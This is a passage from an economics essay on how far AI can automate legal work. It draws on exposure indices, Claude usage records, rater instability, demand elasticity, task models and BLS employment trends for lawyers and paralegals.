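The tasks in a trial also end when the student hands in the work. A lawyer still has to explain the memo to the client, deal with the other side's reply, and remember six months later why she chose one argument over another. These later steps may take her longer if a model wrote the memo. A trial that lasts a few hours can't measure this, so the time savings it finds may be too high for a long case.

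### What people use Claude for

Anthropic's Economic Index records what people choose to ask the company's model Claude to do, whereas tests and trials show what AI can do on assigned tasks. For the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymized conversations, such as whether the user was at work and whether Claude had succeeded.

In a study of the labor market, Anthropic combined these records with O\*NET's tasks and Eloundou and colleagues' β scores to create a measure called "observed exposure". A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and the records contain enough work-related use of Claude for it. It gets full weight if people hand the task over to Claude, and half weight if they use Claude to help them do it. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

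The same hypothetical lawyer spends 25 percent of her hours drafting contracts, 15 percent on legal research, 20 percent negotiating and the rest in court. Her time-weighted β score is 42.5 percent. Suppose Claude's records show enough use for drafting and research but none for negotiating.

| How people use Claude for drafting and research | Observed exposure |
|---|---|
| Always as an assistant (augmentation) | 20% |
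| Half as an assistant, half handing the task over | 30% |
| Always handing the task over (automation) | 40% |

Giving augmentation half weight therefore matters as much as the records do. The weight is a judgment about which use is more likely to affect jobs, and other researchers could reasonably choose a different one.

Anthropic found that actual use of AI was far below what the β scores suggested was possible. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure was 94 percent and the observed figure was 33 percent. Poleg's chart of the published data in *AI usage by occupation* shows that this group had the highest observed figure, so the figure for legal occupations is very unlikely to be above a third. Anthropic gives representing clients in court as an example of work that AI still cannot do.

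Anthropic lists legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checking among the possible reasons for the gap, and all three apply to law firms. Some of the gap may also come from β scores that were too high, so it is not purely a measure of slow adoption.

The records offer a little support for those scores. About 97 percent of Claude use fell on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as at least partly exposed, and 68 percent on tasks that a model could speed up by itself. This is a weak test, however, because many of the tasks they rated as not exposed are physical, such as pruning trees, and people would not ask a chatbot to do them.

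Accounting for success rates lowers the figures for some occupations. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, so its researchers also calculated job coverage adjusted for success and the importance of each task. But Claude judged its own success from the conversation alone, where it could see whether a user seemed satisfied with a draft motion but not whether the court granted it.

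Usage records have other gaps. They cover one company's product, so they miss a firm's use of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. They also sort conversations by task and not by the user's occupation, so when a small landlord has Claude draft a lease, this may count as use of a lawyer's task. A lawyer loses work only if the landlord would otherwise have hired one instead of, for example, copying an old lease.

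Anthropic sells Claude and has a commercial interest in showing that people use it widely, but it also published the finding that use falls well short of the theoretical scores. In April 2026 it added a survey of users, and its June report described the first findings, including how people think AI is changing their work (Anthropic, 2026). The survey can reveal effects that conversations don't show, though people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

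### One task: legal research

Legal research is a good test case because every kind of evidence covers it to some extent. McKinsey may have scored it as not automatable in 2017, while Remus and Levy expected software to save 19 percent of the time spent on it.

| Evidence | What it shows about legal research | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI report, 2025 | AI products answered 200 questions more accurately than lawyers, and in a fraction of the time | Finding the right question, checking the answer |
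| Student trials | Students did better legal work with AI, and a tool based on legal sources added few inventions | Experience, clients, the rest of the case |
| Claude usage records | Whether people use Claude for such work, and whether they hand it over | Whether the answer was right, other companies' products |

Newer tests of legal research are stricter. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, practicing lawyers write the questions and list everything a correct answer must contain, about nine items on average. An answer passes only if it contains all of them. An AI that gets each item right 94 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass a nine-item question about 57 percent of the time.

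The formula from GDPval converts such results into a lawyer's time. Suppose a lawyer could answer a question herself in 25 minutes, a research product takes five, and its answer is good enough 80 percent of the time, which is an invented figure. Not counting time spent checking, her expected time would be 10 minutes, with five for the product and an average of five for redoing the answers that fall short.

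If she spends 10 minutes reading the cases the product cites, the total is 20 minutes and she saves 20 percent, almost exactly what Remus and Levy assumed. To save half her time, she would have to check the answer in two and a half minutes. With a better model, she redoes fewer questions and may come to trust answers after a shorter check. The shorter check matters more, since even a model that was always right would save her only 40 percent if she still spent 10 minutes checking each answer.

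How much time this saves her in a year depends on how much research she does. Research made up 0.5 percent of the hours on the large firms' invoices, so halving it would free 0.25 percent of hours. The hypothetical lawyer who spends 15 percent of her hours on research would free 7.5 percent with the same product and the same accuracy.

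## Measurement errors the estimates share

Every estimate of automatable work depends on guesses about how workers spend their time. Some of the resulting errors barely change the estimate for an occupation, while others can more than double it.

### Old task lists

For most occupations, O\*NET's staff sample workplaces and then workers within them (*ONET Supporting Statement*, 2015). They question experts instead when an occupation is too small or scattered, as about a quarter are (*Summary Brief ONET*, 2020). A sample of workplaces may miss lawyers who practice alone, although the staff can add names from professional associations' membership lists.

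O\*NET's task ratings are older than its update summary suggests. The *Occupation Update Summary* (2026) counts all 923 occupations as updated in 2025, but a new job title is enough to count as an update. Release 30.0, from that year, had new task ratings for only 78 occupations. The main releases since 24.0 have each updated the task ratings of 78 to 100 occupations, so updating them all takes nine to twelve years and the average rating is about five years old.

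The task list for lawyers was updated fairly recently. *Lawyers*, a career information page, shows the list from release 28, and a later version of the page shows the list from release 29.1. The only release in between with new task ratings was 29.0, in 2024, so the list probably changed then. Four litigation tasks moved from "core" to "supplemental": presenting cases to judges and juries, selecting jurors and questioning witnesses, presenting evidence, and preparing briefs and appeals. Negotiating contracts became a core task.

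O\*NET classifies a task as core if at least 67 percent of respondents consider it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. Lawyers may be going to trial less often, or the new sample may have included more lawyers who never do.

The change in the task list affects exposure scores because Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks double weight. The four litigation tasks carry 20 percent of the total weight in the older list and 11 percent in the newer one. If AI could help with none of them and the other tasks averaged 0.5, a lawyer's score would rise from 0.40 to 0.45 with no change in the technology.

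The wording of the tasks is older than the ratings. O\*NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List 23-1011.00 — Lawyers* includes searching "public and other legal records to write opinions or establish ownership", in almost the same words as an early edition of the database. None of the 22 tasks mentions software or checking a contract drafted by a model. O\*NET adds "emerging tasks", including drone work for 55 occupations in release 29.3. But as long as the list omits checking AI output, estimates will count the hours AI saves on drafting and leave out the hours it adds in review.

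Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, estimated how much work a task list can miss. They used a British survey that asks workers about up to 44 activities, a list about as broad as O\*NET's generalized work activities. These activities accounted for only about a third of working hours, ranging from 17 to 46 percent across occupational groups. Like most researchers, Henseke and colleagues assumed that AI could help with the hours not covered about as much as with the rest.

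They tested this assumption by checking how well their index predicted which workers reported using AI. Under the usual assumption, the index scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming that AI could help with none of the missing hours lowered the score to 0.66, and assuming that it could help with all of them lowered it to 0.52. The usual assumption did best on average, but it could still be wrong for lawyers.

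### Guessing the hours

O\*NET's importance and frequency ratings are convenient substitutes for hours spent on each task. The next table gives each of five legal tasks a fixed automatability score and weights the tasks in three ways. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Score | Weight by importance | Weight by frequency | Weight by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and reviewing documents | 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 27% |
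| Studying statutes and decisions | 0.8 | 20% | 8% | 27% |
| Advising clients | 0.2 | 25% | 70% | 23% |
| Negotiating settlements | 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Representing clients in court | 0 | 15% | 2% | 13% |
| Automatable share | | 37% | 28% | 46% |

The importance weights are so similar that the result is close to the five scores' plain average of 36 percent. Client advice dominates the frequency weights because this lawyer answers 70 questions a month but drafts only ten documents. But an answer takes her half an hour and a document takes four hours. Adjusting the frequency weights for these times raises the automatable share by 18 points.

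Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, tried to supply the missing durations for 876 occupations. When they had a language model estimate the durations directly, the hours added up to more than people work. They therefore asked GPT-5.2 the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer each time someone does it. They ranked the tasks from its answers, then solved for durations that fitted the ranking and O\*NET's frequencies and added up to a seven-hour working day.

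The next table compares the share of an occupation that counts as exposed under their time weights with the share under Eloundou and colleagues' weights for core and supplemental tasks.

| Occupation | Exposed share, core and supplemental weights | Exposed share, time weights |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 80% | 68% |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
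| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |

Massage therapists have several exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but spend little time on them. Analysts may have only one or two exposed tasks, which take up most of the day. Weighting tasks by the time spent on them replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, and nine of those that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs.

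These durations are also estimates, since nobody timed the work. In 64 percent of occupations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to drop part of the ranking to find a solution. As a check, they had ten lawyers rank their own tasks by how long each takes. The agreement between the lawyers' combined ranking and the model-based one was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average lawyer's agreement with the combined ranking was 0.67, though that ranking included the lawyer's own.

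Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that weighting tasks by importance, by frequency or equally gave nearly identical exposure scores. This is compatible with the table, because none of those weights includes how long a task takes. Mouchel and colleagues' score of 0.86 for paralegals also leaves out task length, because its time shares are based on how often workers do each task.

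### One code for every lawyer

A prosecutor, a solo practitioner and a merger lawyer all have the same occupation code, so they get the same score. The next table applies the invented scores above to three invented working weeks.

| Task | Score | Prosecutor | Solo practitioner | Merger lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and reviewing documents | 0.7 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Studying statutes and decisions | 0.8 | 15% | 10% | 15% |
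| Advising clients or others | 0.2 | 5% | 45% | 15% |
| Negotiating | 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Representing clients in court | 0 | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Automatable share | | 22% | 39% | 52% |

A correct average for these three lawyers would be 38 percent, which is close to the figure for the solo practitioner but far from the figures for the other two.

Surveys of individual workers can show how much differences within an occupation matter. Arntz and colleagues found that accounting for these differences greatly reduced the estimated number of jobs at high risk. Henseke and colleagues asked 5,784 British workers in 2023 and 2024 how important each activity was in their own job, and found that occupation explained most of the variation in exposure. Graduates had much more exposed jobs than people with only secondary schooling, but at least 86 percent of that gap disappeared when comparing people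 in the same occupation. Average exposure had also risen since 2017, almost entirely because more people worked in exposed occupations, not because the tasks within occupations had changed.

That supports the use of occupational averages, but the survey was not well suited to finding differences between lawyers. The raters scored each activity for 25 broad occupational groups, so two lawyers who called writing long documents essential would get the same score for it, even if one wrote simple wills and the other wrote merger agreements.

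### People and models as raters

An estimate with the right tasks and hours still depends on a judgment of what AI can do. The professionals who compared finished documents for GDPval often disagreed, and someone rating a one-line task description has much less to go on. Most researchers now use language models as raters, which makes it easy to repeat the ratings with a different model.

Exposure scores vary widely with the model that assigns them. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico had three models score the same tasks with Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. The highest model average was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement was as low as 57 percent. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin reported that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14 to 51 percent, depending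 on the model.

Henseke and colleagues used nine models, and the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model. The models still mostly agreed on which jobs were more exposed, with correlations between their rankings of 0.74 to 0.92. Dominski and colleagues found the same pattern with three models, and so did *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026). In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), one Claude model scored 3,666 tasks 8.6 points higher on average than another, and the gap was about the same for low and high scores. A constant gap like this shifts the scores without changing their ranking.

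Henseke and colleagues also tested what causes the disagreement. Running the same model with a different random seed changed little. Switching between versions of Google's Gemini changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. Averaging all nine models raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96 but can't remove an error that all nine share. Their training data probably include the public debate about which jobs AI will affect, so their rankings may all reflect the same conventional wisdom.

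### Cut-offs and the size of a task

Yes-or-no scoring makes levels even less stable. Suppose a lawyer spends 60 percent of a task's time interviewing a witness and 40 percent writing up the interview. If AI can't help with the interview but cuts the writing time by three quarters, it saves 30 percent of the time for the whole task.

| How the researcher scores it | Exposed share |
|---|---|
| Whole task, must save at least 50% | 0% |
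| Whole task, must save at least 25% | 100% |
| Two steps, scored separately, either cut-off | 40% |

Henseke and colleagues measured the effect of the cut-off by raising it from 25 to 50 percent and leaving the other instructions unchanged. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, but the ranking of workers hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two versions.

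The effect of splitting tasks into subtasks depends on how researchers combine the results. Dominski and colleagues split O\*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and averaged the subtask scores, weighted by time. This gave higher scores than rating whole tasks, because a task could receive partial credit. Mouchel and colleagues instead labeled each whole task based on its longest steps.

Their models gave much lower scores with this rule and the background material than without them. The number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, before any adjustment to usage data. Mouchel and colleagues changed all of these inputs at once, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the splitting.

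A rule based on the longest step can miss real uses. In the version adjusted to usage data, about 24 percent of the tasks people used Claude for were rated as not exposed. Most of these tasks included some drafting or record-keeping, but people spent most of the time on something else, as in the witness interview.

### Comparing the indices

Some indices disagree because they assess different technologies, not because of measurement error. Henseke and colleagues' index has a correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities, and *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) also found a negative correlation with them. Frey and Osborne were assessing a technology to which clerks and machine operators seemed most vulnerable. Indices built for generative AI agree much better, and Henseke and colleagues' index has correlations between 0.75 and 0.80 with several of them.

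The indices could still agree because they share the same mistakes, so comparing them with workers' actual use of AI is a better test. Dominski and colleagues compared several measures with a survey of generative AI use at work in 141 occupations. The share of workers using it ranged from 5 percent in some occupations to 87 percent in others.

| Measure | Correlation with reported AI use |
|---|---|
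| Eloundou and colleagues, counting all imagined software (ζ) | 0.73 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans, language modeling | 0.70 |
| Dominski and colleagues, exposure to AI agents | 0.57 |
| Dominski and colleagues, rise in exposure since before chatbots | 0.71 |

The two measures from 2023 did as well as the newest one. A correlation of 0.73 means the index accounts for about half of the variation in use between occupations.

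The 2023 labels were much less useful for predicting which tasks people would use AI for. Mouchel and colleagues tested whether higher exposure scores went with recorded Claude use, looking only at tasks that the labels had counted as at least partly exposed. The 2023 labels scored 0.54, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newer indices scored 0.64 to 0.67. Exposure scores can therefore help predict that lawyers will use AI more than cooks do. They are less useful for deciding which tasks a law firm should start with.

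An index may explain changes in employment in one analysis but not in another. *AI and Jobs* (2025), by the Washington research group EIG, found consistent results across five exposure measures. But Yin and colleagues found that their estimate for US counties changed from significantly negative to insignificantly positive when they switched raters.

Henseke and colleagues found that all nine raters' scores gave nearly the same small negative estimate for pay since 2022, but the scores disagreed on job adverts. Once the researchers allowed for remote work, seven raters' scores showed adverts rising in more exposed occupations and two showed them falling slightly. Highly exposed occupations are mostly those whose workers can work from home, so exposure varies little independently of remote work, and small differences between raters can change the result.

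### Scoring each task alone

All these methods score one task at a time. *AI Exposure Scores* points out that Eloundou and colleagues' rubric covers separate tasks with verifiable results. But legal work usually comes in matters (whole cases or deals), and the steps in a matter depend on each other.

A hypothetical lease negotiation needs 10 hours of reading, 10 of drafting and 20 of negotiating. If AI halves the reading and drafting, adding up the tasks gives a saving of 10 hours, or 25 percent. But the lawyer now knows the lease less well than if she had drafted it herself. If she needs four more hours to prepare for the negotiation, the saving drops to 6 hours, or 15 percent.

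Errors also carry over from one step to the next, much as one missed criterion could fail a whole assignment in Harvey's test. If AI gets each of a matter's six steps right 90 percent of the time, it will get all six right only 53 percent of the time. A lawyer who catches four out of five errors after every step can raise that to 89 percent, but the task lists don't include the time she spends checking.

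Task-by-task scores can also be too low. A lawyer who uses AI for a single step has to give it the background and move the result into her document. An agent that reads the file, drafts the lease and revises it after each round needs the background only once, so it may save more time than the task-by-task scores suggest. Researchers would need to time whole matters to find out which effect is larger.

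### The case for using the scores anyway

Defenders of exposure scores accept many of these criticisms. Dominski and colleagues acknowledge that models disagree about levels, but argue that their own analysis depends mainly on the order of occupations. They also point out that researchers can score every occupation as soon as a new model comes out. Usage surveys come later and cover far fewer occupations, and usage depends on employers' decisions, which are part of what economists want to explain. Records of Claude use cannot replace the scores, because only 7.6 percent of the tasks Mouchel and colleagues matched to them showed any use. Law firms' invoices contain real hours but cover only part of one profession.

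Yin, one of the strongest critics of these measures, wrote that researchers should not abandon them because they remain useful for showing where AI is advancing fastest. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* also accepts them for research but not as a complete guide for policy.

The argument about ranking holds for broad comparisons. All nine of Henseke and colleagues' raters put physical strength and stamina last among the 44 activities, and all kept the three least exposed occupations in the bottom eight. The rankings varied much more near the top, where media professionals placed anywhere from 1st to 15th out of 78. It is therefore safe to say that lawyers are more exposed than roofers, but whether they are more exposed than accountants could depend on the rater.

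Some choices affect the ranking of occupations whichever model does the rating. Mouchel and colleagues' ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 ranking when help from imagined software got half credit, and 0.54 when only direct help counted.

Researchers can track change over time if they keep everything else the same. Dominski and colleagues had the same three models score the same subtasks for four stages of AI, from machine learning before chatbots to agents. Average exposure rose from about 12 to 45 on a 100-point scale, but the size of the rise varied by model. GPT's scores rose least, with the highest average for the first stage and the lowest for the last. Claude's rose most, with the lowest average for the first stage and the highest for the last.

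If an index changes raters between editions, part of any rise in its scores may come from the new rater. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), older models scored tasks about 0.1 lower on average than their successors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The errors matter most for figures quoted as amounts, such as the number of highly exposed workers or the percentage of a lawyer's time that could be automated. Yin recommends publishing the range of plausible results from different methods for such figures. For lawyers' hours, outsiders can calculate this range only from Remus and Levy's estimate, and it runs from about 10 to 21 percent.

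## Why automatable hours are not lost jobs

Suppose machines could do 23 percent of every American lawyer's work. Firms would need 23 percent fewer lawyers only if they adopted all of the technology, spent no time checking its output, and sold the same amount of legal work as before. The last condition matters most, because cheaper legal work may bring in enough new clients that firms need more lawyers than before.

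### When legal work gets cheaper

Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity people buy by about 0.5 percent. Take a firm where technology cuts the time per matter by 23 percent and the fee falls by the same percentage. If ε is the elasticity, the number of matters grows by a factor of 0.77^(−ε), so total hours, as a share of the old total, are

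0.77 × 0.77^(−ε) = 0.77^(1−ε)

| Price elasticity (ε) | Change in matters | Change in total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −23% |
| 0.5 | +14% | −12% |
| 1 | +30% | none |
| 1.5 | +48% | +14% |

The top row uses the constant-volume assumption that Remus and Levy made for the short run. At an elasticity of 1, new matters use up exactly the hours the technology saved.

Elasticity probably varies a lot between clients. A company that is sued has to defend itself whatever lawyers charge. A tenant who now faces eviction without a lawyer might hire one at a lower price, and Remus and Levy noted that most Americans' civil legal needs go unmet. If half of all hours went to corporate clients with an elasticity of 0.5 and half to individuals with an elasticity of 1.5, total hours would rise by about 1 percent. The national number of lawyers' jobs would barely change, even though corporate lawyers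 would lose an eighth of their hours and lawyers for individuals would gain a seventh.

Cheaper lawsuits create work for the other side's lawyers too, and clients may spend what they save on more thorough work. But clients can also use the technology themselves. *U.S. Legal Sector Adds Jobs, but Long-Term Growth Remains Uneven* mentions a general counsel (a company's head lawyer) who used a generative AI model instead of an outside firm for case summaries and data analysis.

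### Whether hourly billing lets prices fall

In the calculation above, the client gets the whole saving. Under hourly billing, a firm that works 23 percent fewer hours at the same rate loses 23 percent of its revenue on the matter. It therefore has a reason to avoid the tool, find more work to do on the matter, or raise its rates. A 30 percent higher rate would restore the old fee. A firm that charges a fixed fee gains from every hour it saves, and can keep the gain until a competitor undercuts it.

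Professional rules limit some of these responses. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, even when AI makes them faster. It added that charging the same flat fee for much less work may be unreasonable. Firms can still raise their hourly rates, as long as the fees remain reasonable.

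The next table shows the change in total hours when clients receive all, half or none of the saving.

| Price elasticity | Fee falls 23% | Fee falls 11.5% | Fee unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −12% | −18% | −23% |
| 1 | none | −13% | −23% |
| 1.5 | +14% | −8% | −23% |

If clients receive half of the saving, hours grow only when the elasticity of demand is above 2.1. The argument that cheaper legal work will protect lawyers' jobs therefore depends on firms cutting their fees.

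There is little evidence on how AI affects legal fees. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), wrote in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* that AI could reduce billable hours and let firms offer more competitive prices. So far the news has mostly been about rising rates, which have helped push some top lawyers' pay above $10 million a year. But a rate increase doesn't show that clients pay more for the same work. If a firm raises its hourly rate by 10 percent and spends 23 percent fewer hours on a matter, its fee falls by about 15 percent.

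### From hours to people

Firms can also cut hours without dismissing anyone. The *Lawyers* page of BLS's career guide projects about 31,500 openings a year between 2024 and 2034, but growth of only about 3,600 jobs a year. The other 27,900 openings come from people retiring or changing occupation, roughly 3 percent of the profession each year. If total hours fell by 12 percent, firms could absorb the drop in a little under four years by leaving those openings unfilled. No working lawyer would lose a job, but law graduates would struggle to find one during those years.

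### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the model most economists now use to think about automation. In it, firms give each task in the economy to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, describes two opposing effects. Moving a task to machines reduces the work available to the people who did it (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs, which raises output and with it demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect).

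In the simplest version, every task receives the same fixed share of spending. If N marks the end of the line of tasks and I the point up to which machines do the work, with the line always one unit long, then total pay is

W = (N − I) × Y

where Y is output. Start with N = 1 and I = 0, so that people do everything. Automating 23 percent of tasks cuts workers' share of income to 77 percent, and total pay stays the same only if output grows by 30 percent. This is the same 30 percent as in the table of elasticities, because an elasticity of 1 means that clients spend a fixed amount.

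Technology can also increase N by creating tasks, such as reviewing an AI system's draft or advising clients on AI regulation. If such tasks added 5 points to the workers' share, output would need to grow by only 22 percent to keep total pay constant.

Workers fare worst when a technology is only slightly cheaper than they are, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so" technology. If a system took over 23 percent of a lawyer's hours at 90 percent of her cost, the cost of a matter would fall by 2.3 percent. At a demand elasticity of 1, lawyers' total hours would drop by 21 percent. Running a language model costs very little compared with a lawyer's time, so legal AI would be so-so mainly if lawyers had to spend a long time checking its work.

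### When the steps depend on each other

The task model, like the exposure scores, assumes that one task can be automated without changing the others. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that most jobs don't work this way. He traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that model, the quality of the output is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task ruins the whole output.

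Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, she spends the freed time on the others and does them better. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a lawyer's matter has four tasks. The quality of each task is the share of her day she spends on it, and the value of the matter is the four qualities multiplied together. The table shows how good a machine must be for handing it one more task to increase that value.

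| Tasks the lawyer still does | Her quality on each | Machine quality needed to take over one more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a lawyer's job consists of four tasks, the firm should hand over the first to a machine that does it less than half as well as she does, because she can use the time saved to do the other three better. Once three tasks are automated, she spends her whole day on the fourth, and a machine can replace her only if it matches the work she does with that much time. Her job would then be 75 percent automated on a task-by-task score, but the firm would still need her for every matter.

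Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation. But they also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together for automation to be worthwhile. Adoption could then jump suddenly even if the technology improved steadily, so slow adoption in law so far is weak evidence about the next few years.

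Under the O-ring argument, automating some tasks makes the remaining work more valuable, but that does not guarantee more jobs. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, argue that automation raises the reward for skill on the remaining tasks while displacing labor on the others. Proofreaders, for example, used to compare manuscripts with printed proofs, a fairly simple job that digital proofs made unnecessary. The number of proofreaders fell, but as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) recounts, they now work more like copy editors, and their wages have risen because fewer people are qualified.

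Automation can also take over the difficult part of a job, so that less qualified people can do the rest. Pay then falls, while employment may grow. Among law students in the GPT-4 trial, quality improved mainly for the weakest, which may be a sign of this pattern. In law, licensing limits this effect.

### Junior lawyers first

Even if the O-ring argument holds for partners, it may not hold for the associates they would have hired. A partner who gets research and first drafts from a machine can concentrate on strategy and clients. A new associate cannot yet do those things well, so she may have little to contribute once the simpler steps are automated. Employers also find it easier to leave a position unfilled than to dismiss an experienced colleague.

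Remus and Levy's billing data only partly support this worry, since the newest associates' hours were only modestly easier to automate than partners'. Language models can now automate more of juniors' work, including much of the analysis and writing. If firms respond by hiring fewer juniors, they will save money now but have fewer experienced lawyers in ten years. Each firm can hope to hire experienced lawyers from a competitor, so no firm has much reason to pay for training juniors.

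### Checking and responsibility

Someone has to be responsible for legal work, and the law generally requires that person to be a lawyer. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts, and she cannot excuse a failure to do so by blaming the software.

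Checking a machine's work uses up some of the hours that automation saves. If a machine does 23 percent of a lawyer's work and reviewing it takes a quarter as long as doing it, the net saving is about 17 percent. If fees fall to match and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, total hours then drop by 9 percent, instead of the 12 percent they would drop without checking. Machovec and colleagues relied on this argument when they projected that lawyers' employment would keep growing. They wrote that people would still have to find errors and make sure that a document captured the client's true intent.

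Responsibility protects the role of lawyer better than the number of lawyers, since one partner can sign a brief whether five associates drafted it or none did. The protection also weakens as models make fewer mistakes, because a lawyer can then reasonably check less.

Rules on who may practice law keep machines from competing with lawyers directly, but they also make it risky to sell cheap automated advice to people who can't afford a lawyer, the clients whose demand would probably grow most. Each state's highest court sets the rules for admission there, and lawyers usually need a law degree and must pass the bar exam. People may represent themselves with a chatbot's help, but a company generally has to appear in court through a lawyer. DoNotPay's founder planned to have his software coach a defendant through a traffic case in 2023, but dropped the plan after, by his account, state bar officials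 threatened him with prosecution.

### Lawyers and paralegals since 2016

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers about their staff's occupations. It counted 619,530 lawyers in May 2016, according to Diamond's *Another banner year for lawyers, BLS reports*. The New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions published the same figure along with the national count of paralegals. Two salary websites that republish BLS data, *Lawyers* and Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*, give the numbers for May 2025.

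| Occupation | May 2016 | May 2025 | Change | McKinsey's automatable share, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 619,530 | 754,500 | +22% | 23% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 277,310 | 392,880 | +42% | 69% |

Paralegal employment grew almost twice as fast as lawyers', although McKinsey, like Frey and Osborne, had considered paralegals far easier to automate. Software may have made paralegals more useful, so that firms gave them work that lawyers used to do. Some of the growth may come from changes in the survey, which BLS did not design for comparisons over time. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, who are 12 percent of lawyers.

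Other support staff seem to have done worse. *U.S. Legal Sector Adds Jobs* cites a Thomson Reuters Institute report that firms had 95 support staff per 100 lawyers in 2017 and 81 in 2023. (The article's wording is "per lawyer", but this must mean per 100 lawyers.) Since the number of paralegals was growing, the losses probably fell mostly on secretaries and clerks, though the institute's firms may not be typical of the employers that BLS surveys.

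Employment in the legal industry has also grown, by 11 percent, from 1,126,300 jobs in August 2017 (Bloomberg Law, 2017) to 1,245,200 in July 2026 (Mehta, 2026, *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*). In June 2026 it reached an all-time high for the third month in a row, according to a Reuters report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Continued Growth in Legal Sector* (2026). Part of this growth is recovery from the financial crisis. The industry had almost 1.18 million jobs in May 2007, just before the crisis. It then contracted sharply (Best Law Firms, *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records. Will the Surge Continue?*), and in August 2017 employment was still well below its old peak.

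These numbers can refute the claim that McKinsey's 23 percent was a forecast of imminent job losses, but not the estimate itself, which gave no date for law firms. Remus and Levy did put their 13 percent on a five-year timescale, but only by assuming that the amount of legal work stayed the same.

Growth in the number of lawyers also doesn't prove that technology had no effect. If demand for legal work had grown by 28 percent while software cut the number of lawyers needed for it by 5 percent, employment would have risen by the same 22 percent. Most of the period also came before language models could do legal work well. LawFuel's *Average Lawyer Salary 2026* (2026) gives 747,750 lawyers for May 2024, and the count rose by only about 6,750 in the following year, compared with an average of 15,000 a year since 2016. One slow year in a sample survey is weak evidence, but that year is the most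 relevant part of the record for judging the effect of current AI.

### The official projections

BLS has lowered its growth projections for legal jobs, particularly for paralegals. It projected that paralegal employment would grow by 15 percent between 2016 and 2026, according to Athens Tech's *Paralegal Studies*. For 2023 to 2033, it projected growth of 1.2 percent for paralegals, 5.2 percent for lawyers, and 4.0 percent for all occupations. For 2024 to 2034, it projected 4 percent growth for lawyers and little or no change for paralegals.

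The newest BLS projections, released in August 2026, show legal occupations as a group growing about as fast as the average from 2025 to 2035, with 82,600 openings a year. That average is low, at 3.5 percent over the decade (BLS, *Employment Projections*, 2026). BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* identifies legal services as one of the areas where AI-related changes are concentrated, so the projection already includes some effect of AI.

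The bureau's record suggests that it often predicts the direction of a change in jobs correctly but gets the size wrong. Paralegals held 285,600 jobs in 2016, and the projected 15 percent growth would have meant about 328,000 by 2026, but they already held 376,200 in 2024. BLS also expected digital cameras to replace film and projected that jobs for photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014. Machovec and colleagues report that they fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800.

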